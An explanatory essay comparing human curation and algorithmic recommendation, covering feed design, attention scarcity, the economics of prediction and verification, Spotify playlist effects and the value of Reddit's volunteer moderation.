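# Curation and Recommendation on Online Platforms: What Each Is Worth When Information Is Abundant

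## What are curation and recommendation?

Curation and recommendation are two ways of choosing which items reach a person when there are far more than anyone could read, watch or hear. Curation is the selection, ordering or framing of material by people who judge what is worth others' time, such as newspaper editors and the people who compile playlists and link newsletters. Recommendation is the automated selection of items for a particular person, based on predictions of how that person will respond. The software that does this, called a recommender system, finds candidate items, scores them for the user and ranks them. YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Netflix all depend on recommender systems. Curation and recommendation both address a shortage of attention, meaning the limited time and mental effort a person can give to information. The economist Herbert Simon saw this shortage as a consequence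 of abundant information.

Moderation is the enforcement of a platform's or community's rules on what may be posted. It also filters what people see, and it normally comes before recommendation. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes platforms removing items that break their policies and then recommending from what remains. The boundary between moderation and recommendation is not sharp, because a platform can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people, which is called demotion. The European Union's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) counts demotion as moderation, alongside removal. *Take the Power Back* (2026), a study of how Instagram users might screen out hate speech, describes a similar overlap for viewers, since filtering out a post and never recommending it have much the same effect for someone who does not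 want to see it.

### One story through four filters

Suppose a reporter learns that a city's water utility knew for a year that its supply was failing safety tests and told nobody. Her story can reach residents by several routes.

Editors choose what goes on a newspaper's front page. They work from the reporter's draft, the day's other stories, a sense of what matters to the city and usually some figures on what readers bought or clicked before. They make one page for everybody and are responsible for it. The European Media Freedom Act defines editorial responsibility as effective control over both the selection of material and its organisation, so responsibility comes with curating. Britain relies on voluntary self-regulation, under a code that binds only publishers that have signed up to the regulator, IPSO. The code, drawn up by the Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026), makes editors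 and publishers responsible for applying it. They must correct a significant inaccuracy, such as misreported test results, promptly and "with due prominence". None of the code's sixteen clauses covers which story should lead, so an editor who buries the test results on page nineteen has broken no rule, and any complaints would come from readers or the owner.

A resident then posts a link on the city's community forum, perhaps one on Reddit. Members vote it up or down, and volunteer moderators can remove it or pin it to the top under the forum's rules. Moderators draw on local knowledge, such as whether there is already a thread, whether the headline oversells the article, and whether the comments are turning nasty. Everyone who visits sees much the same list. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) class forums like this as curation by a community,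 and cite the view that moderators form a middle level of governance between the company and its users. Moderators answer to members, who can complain or leave, and to the platform, which owns the tools. The same person may moderate by deleting an abusive comment and, a minute later, curate by pinning a guide to reading water tests.

The reporter also posts the story from her own account. A chronological feed shows users posts from the accounts they follow, newest first, so the story reaches her followers, and its position depends on when she posted it. Nobody judges its importance and no software makes predictions, because users have already made the selection by choosing whom to follow. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that people usually use "chronological feed" more loosely,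 to include posts by others that followed accounts pass on. Twitter worked almost purely that way until 2016. The person who posts is responsible for the post, the user for her choice of accounts, and the platform for little beyond its rules.

A "Following" tab may not be chronological. In late 2025, X (formerly Twitter) began ranking its "Following" tab by predicted engagement unless users switched back to chronological order, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X*. In February 2026, PiunikaWeb's *X Following feed not in chronological order* reported that the site's testers could find the "most recent" setting in X's mobile apps only on paying accounts, though everyone still had it on the web.

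An engagement-ranked feed is a personal stream of posts ordered mainly by predicted engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. The water story starts in a pool of posts that may number in the billions. Software cuts the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, scores each by how likely the user is to react, and shows the highest-scoring posts. It bases the scores on her past behaviour and that of people like her. *Recommended Selves* (2026) loosely compares this reasoning to an actuary's: people with some trait engaged with posts of this kind, this user has the trait, so she probably will too. A resident who spends time on local news may see the story, while her neighbour, who watches football clips, may never see it. Neither outcome requires anyone at the company to have read it.

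Responsibility for that outcome is hard to place. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform is not liable for illegal content in a post it hosts until it knows about that content. The platform must give the reporter a statement of reasons and a way to complain if it demotes her post for breaking a rule, but not if the post ranks low because of a prediction. It must publish the main parameters of its recommender system and the reasons for their relative importance, but this doesn't explain why her story ranked where it did. The law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that platforms had become much more open about moderation than about how they recommend.

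American judges have moved towards treating feeds as a kind of editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects those who compile and curate other people's speech from being forced to carry messages they would rather exclude. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, by the privacy group EPIC, interprets the ruling as covering feeds only where platforms apply their own content standards. On that reading, ranking by users' behaviour alone may not count as expression.

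### Finding, selecting, ordering, explaining

A filter can do four separate jobs. Somebody or something has to find material, select some of it, put the selection in order, and explain it. Explaining helps with interpretation, which is working out what a piece of information means, whether to trust it and why it matters. For the water story the work divides like this:

| Filter | Finding | Selecting | Ordering | Explaining |
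|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front page | Reporters, news agencies, tip-offs | Editors | Editors, through layout | Headlines, background, comment |
| Community forum | Members who post links | Votes and moderators' removals | Votes and pinned posts | Comments and pinned notes |
| Chronological feed | Followed accounts | The user, by choosing whom to follow | The clock | Whatever posters add |
| Engagement-ranked feed | Software that retrieves candidates | Predicted engagement | Predicted engagement, then adjustments for variety | Whatever posters and commenters add |

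Recommender systems do the first three jobs, at a scale no staff of editors could match, but they don't explain why a highly ranked item matters. Curators may do all four. The editor who leads with the water story can add a box explaining what the safety limit is and who set it. An essay in the Columbia Journalism Review calls good curation harder than writing, because the curator has to find themes and sources and tie them into a broader narrative. The claim comes from a practitioner promoting the craft, but the work does lie in those tasks.

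Some platforms have added explanation to their feeds by having people write it and software choose which explanations appear. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) compares systems in which contributors write short notes giving context to a post and other contributors rate them. An algorithm then picks the notes that raters who have disagreed in the past both found helpful. Twitter's first version, Birdwatch, chose notes by majority vote.

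Selection also has a different effect online than in print, as David Weinberger, who writes about the internet and knowledge, argued in a 2012 KMWorld column, *Curating abundance*. When a library declined to buy a book, readers could get it only with trouble or expense. An online curator makes the items she selects easier to notice and reach, but everything she leaves out stays on the web, usually one click away once somebody discovers it. Many collections can therefore exist side by side, and none has the authority that a single collection used to have. In a blog post, *Curation = Relevancy ranking*, Weinberger calls this kind of selection filtering forward, as opposed to filtering out.

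He is right that the water story stays on the newspaper's site whatever any feed does with it. But in practice, a story far down a feed is close to absent from it. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Narayanan also simulated what happens when a platform makes users slightly less likely to notice a post. A 10% cut hardly changed the post's reach, but a 20% cut reduced it about tenfold. The model is simple and he puts no weight on the exact figures, but it shows how a modest loss of prominence can stop a story from spreading.

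Weinberger also concludes that filtering forward makes web curation indistinguishable from relevancy ranking, though he adds that the relevance is to his own sense of what is important. This qualification matters more than he allows, because a curator can put forward a story she expects few people to click if she thinks they ought to know about it. A system that scores items only by predicted clicks won't do this unless someone gives it another signal.

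### Engagement, preference and value

Marketers use "engagement" loosely, while people who build feeds use it more narrowly. Narayanan defines it as any score based only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. Such scores appeal to engineers because a company can learn within seconds whether a user tapped on a post, but cannot measure how that post affects her loyalty or happiness years later. Stray and colleagues include the purpose of tracking engagement in their definition. They define it as behaviour in the ordinary course of using a platform that its operators *think* correlates with value to the user, the company or someone else. The strength of that correlation is an empirical question.

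Personalisation means fitting the selection to the individual, and it is separate from selecting by engagement. A "most read" list uses engagement but shows everyone the same thing. A reader who ticks boxes for local news and chess gets a personal selection without anyone tracking her clicks. Engagement-ranked feeds combine the two.

The reliance on behaviour draws on the economic idea of revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests she wants. A stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces the term "revealed preference" to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938 and describes problems with relying on either kind. People are not fully rational, so their choices can be misleading. They also misreport what they want, and their answers change with the wording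 of the question.

Recommender systems once relied more on what people said they liked. Netflix used to suggest films that a user would probably rate highly on a scale of one to five, and in 2006 it offered a million dollars for the best improvement to its predictions. Most large platforms have since switched to behavioural signals such as clicks. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons, which are that these signals are far more plentiful and avoid the ambiguity of rating scales, where one person's three stars is another's four. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), companies widely dropped ratings because ratings predicted user behaviour less well. This is a rather circular defence of revealed preference, because if signals are judged by how well they predict clicks, past clicks will tend to do best, whatever people would have preferred on reflection.

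*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) calls what is missing a considered preference, meaning what someone would choose with adequate information, a wider set of options and enough self-control. In the water story, a resident may spend forty minutes in a furious comment thread about the utility's chief executive and two minutes on the notice about which districts should boil their water. Her behaviour suggests that she prefers the thread, though she would probably say in a survey that the notice was worth more. Facebook has surveyed users on whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks about satisfaction with past recommendations, but such surveys reach a very small fraction of users. After a system has been learning from someone for months, it is also hard to tell whether it has identified what she likes, she has changed, or its choices have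 changed her.

Consumer surplus is the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to £15 a month for a newspaper and pays £10 gets £5 of surplus. Most social media costs users no money, so all of its value to them is surplus, and none of it shows up in a price. Economists estimate this surplus by finding out how much money people would need to give a service up. If a person would accept no less than £30 to go without an app for a month, her surplus is about £30. These estimates depend on what people choose or say, which can be a poor guide to value. For example, people can demand a substantial sum to give up an app they wish they had never installed.

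### Most filters are mixtures

Most filters in use combine curation and recommendation. Publishers use audience measurement to learn what people like and plan what to produce, according to the preamble of the Media Freedom Act, so reader behaviour also influences the front page. Editors' judgements can influence recommendations too. Sweden's public broadcaster asks its editors to rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan, and its recommender can use those ratings. On the social network Bluesky, volunteers write their own feed algorithms for others to subscribe to. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 of these feed creators, including one who runs a feed for scientists with moderators for particular subfields. A creator like that exercises a curator's judgement by writing a rule and seldom handles individual posts.

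Engineers at the big platforms do something similar. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, which filled the site with lurid thumbnails. The company then switched to expected watch time, making a single decision for all its users about what deserves attention. Stray and colleagues stress that whoever defines a recommender's metrics has considerable influence over what it does.

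Editorial curation and algorithmic recommendation are hard to combine well, and how best to do so remains an open research problem. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) comes from the builders of POPROX, a platform that sends readers personalised news emails and runs experiments on them. They wanted editors' judgement to determine the top stories, but found they could not fully rely on it for their newsletters and concluded that they would need some algorithmic selection.

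### Reading the evidence

Much of the best evidence on feeds comes from field experiments, which randomly assign real users to different conditions during ordinary use. For example, half the volunteers might keep their engagement-ranked feed while the other half get a chronological one. Because assignment is random, the groups should start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the feed.

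Researchers often report that difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely individuals spread around the average. Suppose people rate their warmth towards the opposing political party from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and one group ends up averaging 42 and the other 40. The effect is 2 divided by 20, or 0.1 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. An effect of 0.5 would move them to about the 69th.

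A result near zero is good evidence that any effect is small only if the margin of error is narrow. Most field experiments also change the feeds of only a few thousand people, so they can detect whether a resident's views shift when her own feed changes, but not whether the reporter would have written a calmer headline about the water if nobody's feed had promoted an angry one.

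## Why would abundant information make attention and interpretation scarce?

Herbert Simon made the argument in his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. He was writing about firms and government offices that received more paper than their managers could read. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints the main passages.

### Simon's argument

Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to rabbits eating lettuce. His neighbours had bought their daughter a pair of rabbits for Easter, one of each sex, and soon there were many. Whether there were too many depended on how much lettuce was available. A world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, which then has to be shared out.

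Simon's rabbit analogy is imperfect, because a rabbit always eats, whereas an unread book takes up nobody's time. People also have just as many waking hours after a million new books come out. But more things now compete for each hour, so a reader gives up more by spending it on any one of them, and she has to spend part of it choosing. Simon's wording allows for this, since he writes of sources that *might* consume attention and of the need to allocate it well.

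He also argued that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and he suggested that his friends work out what the New York Times cost them once they counted the time they spent reading it. If a newspaper costs £3 and a reader who values her time at £20 an hour spends 45 minutes on it, her time is worth £15 and the total cost is £18. Making the paper free would reduce that total by only a sixth, to £15.

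Simon reported that the sum usually alarmed his friends, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions, and he allowed that the benefits might still be larger. The sum also depends heavily on how much an hour of the reader's time is worth. Someone who enjoys reading the newspaper on a train, with nothing else to do, may give up almost nothing.

Simon drew from this a test for any system that handles information, whether a computer or a new department. It reduces the demand on other people's attention only if it takes in more of what they used to receive than it puts out, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". He called a system that passes an "information condenser", a term quoted in the blog post *Information and Attention*. Such a system can receive and store material that other people would have had to take in, or turn it into something that takes less time to absorb. Simon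 thought designers were wrong to start by asking what a system would supply, and should ask instead how much it would allow people not to see.

He gave the example of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind with incoming dispatches whenever a lot was happening in the world, as Mike Caulfield, who writes about digital literacy, recounts in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (2018). The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the minister and his staff could read any faster.

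The test is hard to apply because a digest can pass or fail depending on what its readers give up to read it. Suppose a digest takes 15 minutes to read and has 1,000 subscribers. If they read it instead of their 45-minute newspaper, they save 500 hours in total. If they read it as well as the newspaper, they spend an extra 250 hours.

Simon's test of whether a recommender system condenses information compares the feed with what the user took in before, not with the billions of posts from which the system picks a few hundred, because nobody was reading the billions. A feed that grows from 20 minutes a day to an hour fails the test unless it replaces at least 40 minutes of something else. *Condensing The Iceberg*, an essay in the newsletter Adjacent Possible, applies Simon's term to Twitter and judges it a worse condenser under Elon Musk, because short videos catch the writer's eye without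 matching his interests. This is one user's impression, but it is the sort of comparison the test calls for.

### From attention to interpretation

People can pay attention to something without understanding it. According to Caulfield, the political scientist Karl Deutsch divided attention into steps during the panel discussion of Simon's paper. A person notices something, keeps track of it, interprets it by asking what it resembles, chooses a response, carries it out and learns from the result. A filter can do much of the noticing, but interpretation takes more time, as well as memory. Deutsch worried that Simon was too keen to throw material away, because people make sense of new facts by comparing them with old ones. A resident who sees one figure for lead in her tap water learns little from it unless she knows the legal limit or last year's figure.

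Another panellist, Martin Shubik, pointed out that giving an ordinary stockholder full financial accounts does not protect him, because a swindler can use details and footnotes that the stockholder doesn't understand.

Interpretation gains value as information gets cheaper if the two are complements. Complements are used together, so a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. If information and interpretation were substitutes, meaning that one could replace the other, cheaper information would lower demand for interpretation. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans, and Goldfarb 2016) illustrates both effects with photography. When computer chips made arithmetic cheap, camera makers used it in place of chemistry, which raised the value of digital camera parts and lowered the value of film chemicals.

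The three economists see artificial intelligence as a fall in the cost of prediction. They expect human forecasting skill to become less valuable and human judgement, meaning the weighing of what different outcomes are worth, to become more valuable. Readers commenting on the post pointed out a weakness in this argument. A self-driving car predicts what a human driver would do, so a machine that could predict what people would decide on an ethical question might replace their judgement too. The economists concede in the post that some judgement tasks will become prediction tasks.

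Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb formalized the claim three years later in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019). In their model, the payoff from an action depends on the state of the world. Prediction reveals the state, but it takes time and judgement to learn what the action would be worth in a given state.

A news editor's choice, with invented numbers, shows how attention and interpretation interact. She can lead with a safe story worth 6 or with the water story from the last section, which is worth either 10 or 0. The water story's worth may depend on whether many or few people would read it. These possibilities are all equally likely.

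With a forecast of readership, she need judge only the case that will arise. Half the time the water story is worth 10 there and she runs it. Otherwise she takes the 6, so she averages 8. Without a forecast she has to judge both cases, and she runs the story only if it is worth 10 in both, because a gamble between 10 and 0 averages 5. That happens a quarter of the time and gives her an average of 7. Judging also takes time, and news goes stale, so each round of judging may cost her some of the value:

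| Value lost in each round of judging | Best average with a forecast | Best average without one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| None | 8.0 | 7.0 |

When the loss is 30%, judging is too slow to be worth doing, and she runs the safe story either way. If she speeds up and the loss falls from 20% to 10%, she gains 0.8 with a forecast and only 0.1 without one. The forecast makes better judgement more valuable, so the two are complements. If she speeds up further and the loss falls from 10% to nothing, she gains 0.8 with the forecast and 0.9 without it. The two are now substitutes, because an editor who judges instantly can cover both cases herself and needs a forecast slightly less.

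Agrawal and colleagues prove the general version, in which prediction and judgement are complements up to a threshold of judging ability and substitutes beyond it. Abundant prediction therefore raises the value of judgement only below that threshold. The model also assumes that only people can work out payoffs, so it can't be used to predict whether machines will learn to do so, which is what readers of the earlier post asked.

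### Checking as the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, drop that assumption. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) They expect AI agents to learn to spot opportunities and choose actions for themselves, while people's capacity to check the results stays scarce. A manager who can judge one agent's work well may not have time to judge the work of a hundred.

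They compare two costs for each task:

- Cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- Cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth shows ÷ expert's experience

Difficulty here means roughly how many things a machine would have to measure to do a task. Doubling computing power halves the cost of doing the task but doesn't reduce the cost of checking the result. An error in computer code can show up within milliseconds, while it can take years to learn whether a venture capital investment was a good one. Experts can often tell sooner how something will turn out, but they also charge more.

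Firms automate a task when a machine costs less than a human worker, and they check the output when checking costs less than they are willing to spend on it. Suppose an expert earns £60 an hour, and her experience cuts the time needed to find out whether the output is right from ten hours to two and a half. Checking then costs £150. A firm that would spend at most £100 will skip the check, and if the machine does the job for 50p, the firm may well use the output anyway. Catalini and colleagues expect more work to be automated without being checked, because automation removes the junior work through which people become experts, and experts who correct machines produce the data that trains their replacements. Better inspection tools, simulated practice and legal liability for errors would all help to counter this trend.

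Catalini and colleagues have not tested the model on data. They describe its predictions as testable, draw its charts with illustrative values, and cite other researchers' findings that fit parts of it, such as a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. A press release, MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), credits Catalini with having "found" that biology fixes the time a person needs to check work, but this is closer to a premise of the model than a result. An equally important premise is that the cost of checking includes the expert's wage for the whole wait until the truth comes out, because she is liable until then. This makes questions that settle slowly look very expensive to check, even when the checking itself takes an afternoon.

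The paper is about firms delegating work, so it doesn't apply directly to what people read. Verification covers only one part of interpretation, deciding whether to trust something. Readers can also share a check. No resident would spend £400 to have the utility's figures examined if the answer is worth £1 to her, but a reporter who does it once for 10,000 residents produces £10,000 of value. The work of checking therefore grows more with the number of separate claims than with the number of readers, so cheap machine-written material could strain the capacity to check.

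### Poor filters, or too little worth finding?

In *It's Not Information Overload. It's Filter Failure* (2010), the internet writer Clay Shirky attributes the feeling of overload to failing filters rather than to the amount of information. He dates the surplus to the 1500s, when printing had already given literate people access to more books than they could read in a lifetime. Publishers had to pay for a print run before selling any of it, so they had good reason to choose carefully. The internet removed that reason by making publishing almost free, and filtering now happens after publication, if at all. Shirky also tracked the spam in his own inbox. On days when it seemed to have doubled, it had risen by only 25%, which was enough to overwhelm the filters and habits he relied on.

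Blaming broken filters is largely compatible with Simon's argument, since a broken filter would do no harm to someone with unlimited time. But if readers have had too much to read for 500 years, abundance alone can't explain why filters should have become more valuable recently. The explanation also has to include the collapse of the old filter, which was the publisher's financial risk.

Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and culture, reversed Shirky's slogan in *Situational overload and ambient overload*, published on Rough Type. Carr agrees that filters have become very good at finding a needle in a haystack. He thinks people now feel overloaded because they face "haystack-sized piles of needles", and each improvement in filtering adds to the pile of things they want to read. Carr offers no measurements, and his evidence is mainly that people feel more overloaded than ever despite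 centuries of better filters. Still, his mechanism would explain how a feed could select excellent material and fail Simon's test.

Caulfield objects in *Information Underload* that good material is what's scarce, and that better ways of finding it won't help much. IBM had promoted its Watson system as a way to use the thousands of cancer papers that no doctor has time to read. Caulfield quotes David Howard, a health policy scholar, who said the real problem was that few of those papers reported high-quality randomised trials. Oncologists often had to choose between drugs that nobody had compared directly. Similarly, Netflix spent years matching subscribers to films that weren't worth watching, and became useful when it invested in better ones.

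He is right that no filter can supply what nobody has produced. If the reporter had never obtained the water utility's test results, a perfect feed would have had nothing to show. His examples differ from this case, though. A commenter replied that more good films exist than ever, that licensing had limited Netflix's catalogue, and that finding things still matters where people's tastes differ. The cancer case also supports the value of interpretation to some extent, because a doctor facing thousands of papers needs someone to tell her which few to believe.

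### Scarce does not mean well paid

A skill has gained value if people would give up more for its results, whether or not those who have the skill earn more. If a retired chemist spends five hours explaining the water results on the city forum, and 5,000 residents would each have paid £2 for the explanation, she has created £10,000 of value and earned nothing. If she had charged for it, one subscriber could have reposted the main points. And if twenty other chemists in the city could do the job, competition would push her fee down towards the cost of five hours' work.

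Caulfield gives a related reason why investors prefer needle-finders, his term for platforms that find good material, to the people who make it. He thinks producing good material costs perhaps ninety cents for every dollar it earns, however large the producer grows, while a platform can add users at almost no cost.

In *Finding Closure* (2026), a theoretical paper in the Marxist tradition, the sociologist Marco Briziarelli goes further and argues that platforms profit from making interpretation scarce. He holds that ranked feeds, autoplay and infinite scroll remove the pauses in which a person might trace a clip to its source, check whether it is complete, or tolerate not knowing yet. A long article that explains the history behind an assassination spreads slowly, while a 15-second clip with an angry caption spreads fast because it takes no effort to interpret. Platforms earn advertising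 money from that speed and leave users to reconstruct the context unpaid.

If Briziarelli is right, the design of feeds causes part of the shortage, and a slower feed with the same number of posts would leave people more time to interpret them. He cites indirect evidence, including research showing that false news travelled faster than true news on Twitter and that emotional wording increases sharing. Those findings concern what spreads, not how long people spend working out what a post means. He describes the effect as a tendency of commercial platforms and names Wikipedia and Mastodon as exceptions. His remedies, which he calls speculative, include a waiting period before sharing. A platform could test his claim with a field experiment on that delay, measuring how well users understood what they had read.

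### Which steps need evidence

Part of the answer follows from arithmetic or definition. Hours are limited, so time spent on one item is unavailable for another, and even a free article takes time to read. A filter saves attention if it replaces more reading than it adds. If two inputs are complements, making one cheaper raises demand for the other.

Whether information and interpretation are complements is an empirical question. People offered more news might look for more help in making sense of it, or they might skim and move on, and we can learn which only by observing their behaviour. Whether machines can do the interpreting is also an empirical question. If they can, cheap computing would lower the value of human interpreters instead of raising it. Carr's claim that better filters make people read more can be tested by changing people's feeds and recording their total reading time,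 including time spent reading elsewhere. To find out whether the people who select and explain information get any of the value they create, researchers can look at their income.

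## How do human curators create value, and who pays for it?

A curator does a job once that many readers would otherwise each have to do themselves or leave undone. The value can be large even when she earns nothing, as with the retired chemist who explained the water results. When a curator is paid, the money comes from her readers, advertisers or the platform that employs her. Otherwise, she gives her time for free.

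### Sharing the cost of looking

Suppose a curator reads 100 articles at five minutes each and sends her subscribers the best five. She spends 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. If 10,000 people subscribe, that comes to 0.05 minutes of her time for each of them, which is three seconds. Her work is the same however many people read the list, so the cost per reader falls as the audience grows. If her time is worth £20 an hour, the job costs £167 in all:

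| Readers sharing the work | Curator's minutes per reader | Cost per reader |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.7p |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 17p |
| 100 | 5 | £1.67 |
| 10 | 50 | £16.67 |

Without the curator, most of these readers would have read whatever five articles they happened to find rather than spend eight hours searching. Her value to each of them is therefore how much better her five articles are, not 500 minutes saved. If that improvement is worth 20p to each reader, 10,000 readers gain £2,000 from work that costs £167. With only 100 readers, the total gain is £20, so the work isn't worth doing.

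The calculation also assumes that readers want the same things. Suppose the 10,000 divide evenly among 50 interests, from water policy to chess. A list of five articles can serve at most five of them. Fifty curators could serve everybody, but each would have only 200 readers, and the cost would rise to 83p per reader for a service worth 20p. Curation therefore pays best where a large audience shares a taste or a concern, as with the front page of a city newspaper or a country's pop music. Small audiences get curation when each member values it highly, as professionals may value a trade newsletter, or when someone does it for free, as many volunteers do when they write custom feeds on Bluesky.

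### What a playlist moves

Playlists compiled by Spotify's own curators offer some of the best measurements of how much a curator's choice matters. In *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020) studied the ones that are the same for every listener. The largest, Today's Top Hits, had 18.5 million followers at the end of 2017. They looked at the days around a song's arrival and departure, when its potential audience changes abruptly. Comparing songs on the list with songs off it would mislead, because editors pick songs they expect to succeed and have usually tried them on smaller lists first.

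When editors added Kane Brown's "What Ifs" to a playlist on 5 October 2017, the combined following of the playlists carrying it rose from 11.6 million to 29.2 million, and its daily streams in the United States rose by roughly 100,000. When the editors dropped it on 2 November, its daily streams fell by about the same amount.

Across all the songs studied, joining the list added 3.3 daily streams for every million in a country's annual total, and leaving it removed 2.8. Multiplying the average of the two by the 85 billion streams in the data and by the roughly 74 days a song stays on the list gives 19.4 million extra streams, nearly a quarter of the average total for songs that make the list. At about $4 per thousand streams, that is worth about $77,000. An earlier version, *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery*, reports the same gain of almost 20 million streams but values it at $116,000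 to $163,000, so the dollar value depends heavily on how much Spotify is assumed to pay per stream.

Songs were already gaining streams when editors added them to playlists, so a small part of the jump may come from that trend. Aguiar and Waldfogel also had data on only each country's 200 most-streamed songs per day, and the effect on obscure songs may differ.

Aguiar and Waldfogel's work on New Music Friday, a weekly list of 50 new songs for each country, helps to separate editors' ability to predict hits from their influence on which songs become hits. Songs ranked first were over 80 percentage points more likely than songs ranked 50th to reach that country's daily top 200. But editors in different countries often rank the same song differently, and when Aguiar and Waldfogel compared each song with itself across countries, the gap shrank to just under 50 points. Position on the list therefore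 accounted for about three-fifths of the difference, and the editors' ability to predict hits accounted for much of the rest. This comparison assumes that tastes are similar across countries, and the results barely changed when they compared only English-speaking or only Spanish-speaking countries.

Stream counts measure what people listened to, but they don't measure how much listeners gained. A play for one song often replaces a play for another, and the two economists leave open whether people enjoyed the promoted songs more than the ones they would have heard instead.

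Playlists seem to help some listeners find songs they want to keep hearing. UNSW BusinessThink's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand* describes a study by Nils Wlömert, Dominik Papies and Harald van Heerde of 200,455 cases in which a song joined a playlist and later left it. Compared with matched songs, streams rose by 8.5% on average while the song was on the playlist and stayed about 4% higher afterwards. Playlists in the top fifth by followers raised streams by 21.6%, while those in the bottom fifth had no measurable effect. Songs that fitted a playlist poorly gained less while they were on it, but their lasting gain was roughly twice as large. An editor who chooses only songs that fit well may therefore keep people listening now but help them discover less music.

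### Whose ends the playlists serve

Spotify has a financial interest in which songs its editors promote because it pays royalties to the labels. People in the industry generally believe that independent labels charge it less than the three majors (Universal, Sony and Warner), although the contracts are secret. *Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024) tracked 3,267 playlists of new music on Spotify. Spotify's own playlists had about 80% of the followers. Independent labels' share of the promotion, weighted by playlist followers, rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020.

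Some of that rise has an innocent explanation. Independent labels were releasing more music, and the number of playlist slots doubled to 237,000. Curators went from trying about 2,000 new independent songs a week to about 4,000, and so found more songs that people liked. The number of new major-label songs they tried stayed below 1,000 a week.

To find out whether Spotify also favoured independent music, Aguiar and colleagues compared songs that had received equal promotion. If editors treat all labels alike, a major-label song and an independent song with the same playlist following should do equally well afterwards. On Spotify's own playlists the major-label songs did better, which implies that editors had promoted independent songs more than their prospects justified. On playlists run by the major labels, the gap was about a third as large. The raw figures are consistent with this, since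 major-label songs were 14 times as likely as independent ones to reach the worldwide top 200, but only 2.6 times as likely to get onto a Spotify playlist with at least half a million followers.

The test can't establish a motive. Outside curators, who have no royalties to save, showed an even larger gap, though independent labels run many of the outside playlists. Major-label songs might also do better later because of something curators fail to notice. Whatever the editors intended, the shift was in the direction that saves Spotify money. The share of its royalties going to independent labels outside the Merlin licensing network doubled from 13% in 2017 to 26% in 2023, and the playlists explain part of that increase.

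Listeners may do little to limit this kind of steering. Pandora, an American internet radio service, found in an experiment that it could play more or less of any major label's music without a significant negative reaction from listeners. The substitutes may have been nearly as good, in which case listeners lost little. American radio gave the majors roughly 90% of airplay among its top 100 songs throughout those years, so a musician on a small label might well prefer Spotify's bias to radio's.

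### Pricing the work that Reddit gets free

Unpaid volunteers run each of Reddit's communities, called subreddits, and most of their work is hard for members to see. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, obtained the private logs of over 900 moderator accounts in 126 subreddits and found 64 types of action. Bots carried out 73% of the actions, mostly removals and routine notices. On an average day the human moderators approved about 2,200 posts and comments and removed about 2,300. They also labelled posts, pinned them, banned users and dismissed complaints. Approvals and bans leave almost no public trace, so researchers who count removed comments miss much of the work.

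Other parts of the job involve interpretation. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026), a study of a Facebook group for Bangladeshis who want to study abroad, describes moderators' "epistemic labor", the work of keeping the group's information useful and reliable. The moderators used Facebook's filters but resisted the idea that automation could replace their judgement. According to *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025), volunteer moderators also welcome newcomers, teach them the rules, encourage good discussion and sometimes organise events.

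Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, used the same logs to put a price on Reddit's moderation. The logs record when each action ended but not how long it took, so they measured the gap between actions and treated any gap over 60 seconds as a break. For the first action after a break, they used the time that moderator typically spent on that kind of action. They then built a statistical model from 378 active moderators, using public measures such as how often a moderator posted comments under the official badge, and applied it to all 21,522 active moderators.

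The model estimated that Reddit's moderators together worked 466 hours a day in 2020. At $20 an hour, the median rate American moderators asked for on the freelance marketplace Upwork, that work was worth $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue. The estimate ranged from $1.0 million at the median rate for Filipino moderators to $4.4 million at the average rate for Americans. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit's moderators, still uses the $3.4 million figure, and no newer estimate seems to have replaced it.

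Li and colleagues stress that their estimate is a lower bound. The logs leave out messages to members, arguments among moderators on other sites, time spent writing bots and everything in private communities. The 60-second rule also undercounts slow, careful curation. If a moderator spends ten minutes checking whether the water story's headline is fair before approving it, the method counts only her usual few seconds.

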